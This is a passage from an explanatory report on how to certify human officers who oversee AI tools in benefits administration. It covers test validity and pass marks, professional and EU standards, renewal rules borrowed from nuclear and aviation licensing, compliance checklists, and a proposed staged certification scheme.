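| 0.32 | Average for SJTs in medical selection | 60 |
| 0.50 | An optimistic assumption | 67 |
| 0.95 | The correlation needed for 90% | 90 |

If a certification test has the typical validity of an SJT, 42 of every 100 officers it certifies would not be competent. The figure for AI overseers could be higher or lower, because that validity mostly reflects how well SJTs predict supervisors' ratings, not how many errors people catch.

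No realistic test would do as well as the one in the last row. If a test measured exactly the right ability with a reliability of 0.85, its scores would correlate with that ability at about 0.92, and 87 of 100 passers would be competent. Some false passes are therefore unavoidable, and an agency has to decide how many it can accept.

The result also depends on how many candidates are competent. If 80% are competent and half pass a test with a correlation of 0.26, about 86% of those who pass will be competent, only slightly more than the 80% the agency would get by certifying people at random. About three-quarters of those who fail will also be competent. If only 20% of candidates are competent, about three-quarters of those who pass will not be. An agency can't interpret a pass without a rough idea of how many of its officers are competent, and few agencies have measured that.

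### Moving the pass mark

A higher pass mark reduces false passes but also fails more people who are competent. The table shows this for 1,000 candidates, 500 of them competent.

| Candidates who pass | False passes, r = 0.26 | Competent people who fail, r = 0.26 | False passes, r = 0.50 | Competent people who fail, r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 342 | 92 | 310 | 60 |
| 500 | 208 | 208 | 167 | 167 |
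| 250 | 92 | 342 | 60 | 310 |
| 100 | 32 | 432 | 16 | 416 |

With a correlation of 0.26, an agency that passes only the top tenth will still certify 32 people who are not competent and turn away 432 competent people.

The pass mark should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the agency considers a false pass four times as harmful as failing a competent officer, it should certify only people who are at least 80% likely to be competent. If the test's validity (r) is 0.50, about 7% of candidates score high enough to meet that standard. If r is 0.26, only about one in 1,100 does, because a candidate would have to score more than three standard deviations above the average.

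The same half-hour test can still be worth using to choose among applicants. If an employer needs 100 officers from these 1,000 applicants and hires the top scorers, 68 of them will be competent, compared with 50 if it hired at random. Their average performance will also be almost half a standard deviation higher. But if the employer certified all 100 as competent, 32 of the certificates would be false.

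Many of these false passes will be officers who only just miss the standard, but the agency may care more about the worst performers. If half of the 1,000 candidates pass, they will include 32 of the 100 weakest when r is 0.26, and 16 when r is 0.50. An SJT therefore screens out most of the weakest candidates, but it lets too many through for a pass to guarantee competence.

### Setting the standard

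The calculations so far assume that the agency knows where "competent" begins. Choosing that point is called standard setting, and many professional exams use a method that the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone who is only just competent. For each item, the experts estimate the probability that such a person would answer correctly. The developers average the estimates for each item, then add up the averages to get the pass mark.

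A 40-item SJT might give one point for each best answer. In one item, the employer's letter is undated, and the best answer is to ring the employer before deciding. If the experts think 70 of 100 borderline officers would choose this, the item adds 0.7 to the pass mark. If all 40 items add up to 27.2, an officer needs 28 points to pass. In many versions of the method, the experts see how real candidates did on each item, discuss their estimates and revise them.

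The pass mark can depend heavily on who is on the panel. A slightly stricter panel might arrive at 29.2, so officers would need 30 points. If scores average 28 with a standard deviation of 5, the pass rate would drop from about 54% to 38%. Experts usually decide the best answers in an SJT too, so a panel that trusts the tool too much could distort both the scoring key and the pass mark.

The Angoff method also doesn't determine how many errors an overseer may miss. For a test with real files, the agency can start from the harm it is willing to accept. If the tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims and the agency decides that no more than 20 should get through, officers as a group must catch at least 80% of them. An SJT score has no such direct link to harm. The agency could create one by giving the test to officers whose catch rates are known from planted errors, then finding the score that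 best separates good overseers from poor ones. If the two groups' scores overlap widely, no pass mark will separate them well.

### Professional rules for certification

In the United States, the main professional guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish jointly. It treats licensing and certification differently from hiring. A licensing exam has to establish that candidates have the knowledge and skills that competent practice requires, but it does not have to predict who will do best in a particular job. The main evidence that candidates who pass have this knowledge and skill is an analysis of the work and of how well the exam covers it.

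Few people would abolish medical licensing exams, even though the scores predict doctors' later performance only moderately. A supporter of SJT certification could use the same defence against the calculation of false passes, but it works only for an exam that covers the essential parts of the job. Detecting errors is essential to overseeing AI, and an SJT that describes the error to the candidate doesn't test it. The defence would suit a test with realistic files much better.

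The AERA, APA and NCME standards also advise basing the pass mark on what competent practice requires, and not adjusting it to control how many people pass. An agency that needs 200 overseers by December 2027 might be tempted to lower the pass mark to get enough passes. Test developers should also estimate how often people would get the same result if they took the test again. With a reliability of 0.85 and a pass mark at the average score, about 18% of people would pass one time and fail the other.

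The international standard ISO/IEC 17024 requires organisations that certify people to define the job and the competence needed for it, assess candidates fairly, and set rules for renewing, suspending and withdrawing certificates. An organisation that also trains candidates must manage the threat to its impartiality. Following these rules would protect a certificate for overseers against several kinds of abuse, but a well-run organisation can still use a test that measures the wrong thing.

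### Separate thresholds or a single total

An agency that uses several tests has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose an officer scores 95% on the benefit rules, 90% on an SJT and 40% on finding errors in files. The officer's average is 75%, so they would pass if the agency required an average of 70% but fail if it required at least 60% on each test.

Verí proposes separate thresholds for people who supervise AI agents, so that strength in one area can't hide a dangerous weakness in another. For example, a high knowledge score would not make up for letting an agent change files during a task that only required reading them. Test designers could also specify a few serious safety failures that automatically fail a candidate, and score ordinary mistakes as usual.

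With separate thresholds, each extra test gives a competent person another chance to fail. An officer with a 90% chance of passing each of three tests will pass all three only about 73% of the time, if the results are independent. Letting people retake only the part they failed reduces this problem but also gives weak candidates another chance to pass by luck. Verí found no studies comparing separate thresholds with weighted totals for workplace decisions about AI, and no validated workplace pass marks for either.

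### Standards for AI oversight

New technical standards are unlikely to settle what an overseer must be able to do. ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), applies to all types of organisations. It was still a draft in November 2025, and Verí cites it as a final draft in September 2026. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so it would not set a pass mark.

The European standard matters more for the AI Act, because a provider that follows a standard formally recognised by the EU can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The draft, prEN 18229-3, appeared in August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN's contents list for the draft includes clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, and training material for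 overseers. The only clause whose title refers to people's competency is about those who review matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places.

The clause on testing for automation bias could be important, but Article 14 places its duties on providers. A provider would be more likely to test whether its design leads people to over-rely on the system than whether a particular benefits officer is fit to use it.

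Providers may still have to describe the competencies that a deployer's overseers need. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (February 2026), from the German engineering association VDE, reported that the planned standard would cover these requirements as part of the instructions for use. A benefits office might then learn from the tool's manual that overseers need to know unemployment law, but it would still have to find out whether its officers know it.

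Europe already has a competence standard for professional AI ethicists, EN 18274:2026, which the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité lists as published. This suggests that standards bodies are willing to define competence for people who work on AI, although an ethicist's job is very different from checking a queue of claims.

### Current certificates

Most of the established AI certificates are for people who secure or govern AI systems. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) lists CompTIA's SecAI+ (started in February 2026), ISACA's AAISM and the IAPP's AIGP, among others. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2, an association of cybersecurity professionals, expects to launch its own AI security certificate in early 2027 and is looking for 3,000 volunteers for a pilot exam. A pilot of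 that size can show a lot about how difficult and consistent the questions are, but ISC2 would also need data from people's jobs to find out whether those who pass do better work.

A newer exam, GH-700, comes closer to everyday oversight. It is for business users of AI agents and, according to Sutheesh's *GH-700 Agentic AI Business Professional Study Guide* (2026), covers human oversight, GitHub, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and business workflows. Since oversight is only one of several topics, a pass would be weak evidence of the ability to oversee AI. The exam was still in its trial phase in October 2026, and Sutheesh's guide already offered 250 practice questions.

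An employer can reasonably treat any of these certificates as a sign of general knowledge, but it would have to test people on a particular benefits tool's output to establish that they can catch that tool's errors.

### Renewal rules for reactor operators and pilots

In the United States, passing an exam once is not enough to keep operating a nuclear reactor or flying an airliner. Sections 55.53 to 55.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations contain the rules for reactor operators (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*), and section 121.439 of Title 14 contains the rule on airline pilots' recent experience (eCFR, *Pilot qualification*).

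| | Operator of a power reactor | Airline pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What the qualification covers | One facility, and only the controls named in the licence | One type of airplane |
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, which may be in an approved simulator |
| Return after too little practice | 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure |
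| Regular tests | A written exam in each training cycle of up to 24 months, and an operating test every year | Separate rules on training and checking |
| Expiry | After six years, or on leaving the employer | None in this rule |

Reactor operators must pass both the written exam and the operating test, so knowing the right procedure does not make up for being unable to carry it out. For AI overseers, an SJT is like the written exam, and a set of files with planted errors is like the operating test.

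The nuclear rules also cover events too rare to practise at work. Each year, operators must rehearse emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, on a simulator if necessary. The simulator must closely reproduce their own plant, and operators must keep up with changes to the plant's design. The equivalent for a benefits officer would be an annual exercise on the rare faults of the current tool, and a briefing whenever the tool changes.

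A certificate should name the tool it covers, just as a reactor operator's qualification is tied to one reactor, until somebody measures how much skill carries over between tools. This may seem excessive for office work, since a person who moves between two similar benefits tools probably keeps much of their skill, as pilots keep some when they change airplanes.

Practice rules do not guarantee skill either. Gan and Gan recount how the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, because continuous use of automation did not reinforce their manual skills. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at manual flying, and was poorly placed to determine how often they practised. A benefits office could easily repeat this mistake by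 recording its officers' training hours without measuring whether they still find errors.

### Checklists and tests of the whole arrangement

A regulator could also check compliance without certifying overseers. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum contrast checklists with experiments that test whether oversight works.

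A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether anyone has told the overseer about automation bias. It is quick, and an auditor can use it in many workplaces. It can also include conditions that a test of the overseer would miss, such as whether the overseer has the authority to override the system.

An office can meet every requirement on a checklist while its officers miss most of the errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that such a list can never be complete, because each requirement could be broken down into ever more specific ones. Without concrete standards, an organisation could also justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

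Some researchers defend a more modest use of checklists. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) use one in training to help people who don't know where to begin with a complicated case. They tell participants that the list is incomplete and have them discuss which problems are serious. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the AI Act's requirements into questions for providers of hiring software, partly to help them collect evidence of compliance. Both lists are meant to start an inquiry, but a certificate could discourage one if organisations treat certifying the overseer as just another box to tick.

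In the kind of experiment Langer, Lazar and Baum describe, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and chose the right decisions to override. Researchers could also compare different screens or working conditions. The result would reflect the whole arrangement, including the quality of the files and the time available, so it would come closest to measuring what the law is meant to achieve.

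Such experiments are expensive and require people who know how to run them, which is a particular problem for small firms. The findings may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

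Individual tests are still necessary when the whole arrangement is tested. If 19 officers each catch 80% of errors and one catches none, the office as a whole still catches 76%. That may satisfy a regulator, but every wrong recommendation that reaches the twentieth officer gets through. A test of individuals can identify this officer even if it can't rank the other 19 correctly.

### The case against relying on human oversight

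Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, has a more basic objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies also, in Green's view, make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable because a person is supposedly in control. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency adopted the system.

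Other researchers share at least part of this concern. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) notes evidence that people are unreliable overseers and suggests that they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may be impossible for people in some settings.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's pessimism, since even experts often made mistakes when the AI did. But overseers who catch half of the errors still prevent harm, as long as they don't add as many mistakes of their own. The evidence shows that an agency should not approve a dangerous system on the assumption that someone will catch its mistakes, but it doesn't show that human review is useless.

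Green's argument also affects how an agency should interpret failed tests. If most experienced officers fail a realistic test, the agency should consider that the task may be too hard for people and that it should not use the tool in this way, as well as that it might need better officers or more training. An agency that uses certification only to reject officers would overlook this possibility. Using the results to decide whether to reject the tool as well would provide some of the evidence Green asks for.

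### A proposal for staged certification

The following proposed scheme for a benefits office combines a checklist, a test of the whole arrangement and tests of individuals. Nobody has tested the full scheme.

1. **Test whether people can oversee the tool.** Before adopting it, the office gives a group of experienced officers realistic files with planted errors and the normal amount of time. If the group misses more errors than the agency can accept, the office changes the tool or the workload, or does without the tool.
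2. **Check the working conditions.** An auditor uses a checklist to confirm that files are complete, that officers have the time and authority to override the tool, and that a team acts on their reports.
3. **Test knowledge and decisions.** Officers take a knowledge test on the benefit rules and the tool's known faults. They also take a supervised SJT about what to do after finding a fault, with best answers that depend on the facts. The SJT has a low pass mark, because its job is to find people with seriously poor judgment, who then get training and a new set of items.
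4. **Test detection.** Officers check files under supervision, some with the office's approved AI assistant and some without. They must meet one threshold for errors caught and another for false alarms.
5. **Issue a limited certificate.** It names the tool, its version and the type of claim. For the first six months it is provisional, and the office plants errors in the officer's ordinary queue.
6. **Renew it through practice and testing.** Officers decide a minimum number of claims without the tool each quarter and repeat the detection test every year with new faults. They also take a short test after a major update, and work under supervision after a long absence.

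An officer who fails the detection test should not be certified, whatever their SJT score. An officer who finds every error but would hide a fault to protect the team's targets should not be certified either. An SJT is one of the few practical ways to look for such dishonesty, although a dishonest officer can give the right answer.

Certification would rely mainly on the detection test to separate good officers from poor ones. Suppose the test contains 40 errors and an officer must catch at least 32 to pass. An officer who catches 90% of such errors in the long run would pass about 98% of the time, and one who catches 60% would pass less than 1% of the time. Someone at 70% would still pass about one time in nine. With 40 correct files added to measure false alarms, the test would take almost seven hours at five minutes per file. That is reasonable for a person who will sign 2,000 decisions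 a year, but a regulator could hardly demand it for every minor use of AI.

These probabilities apply only to errors like those in the test. To find out how many false passes and false failures the scheme produces on the job, the agency would have to follow up both people who passed and people who failed. It could let some officers who narrowly failed continue under supervision, with a second person checking every claim, and give them the same planted errors as the certified officers. If the two groups catch about the same share of the errors, the pass mark is excluding people for no good reason, and the agency should change the test or the mark.
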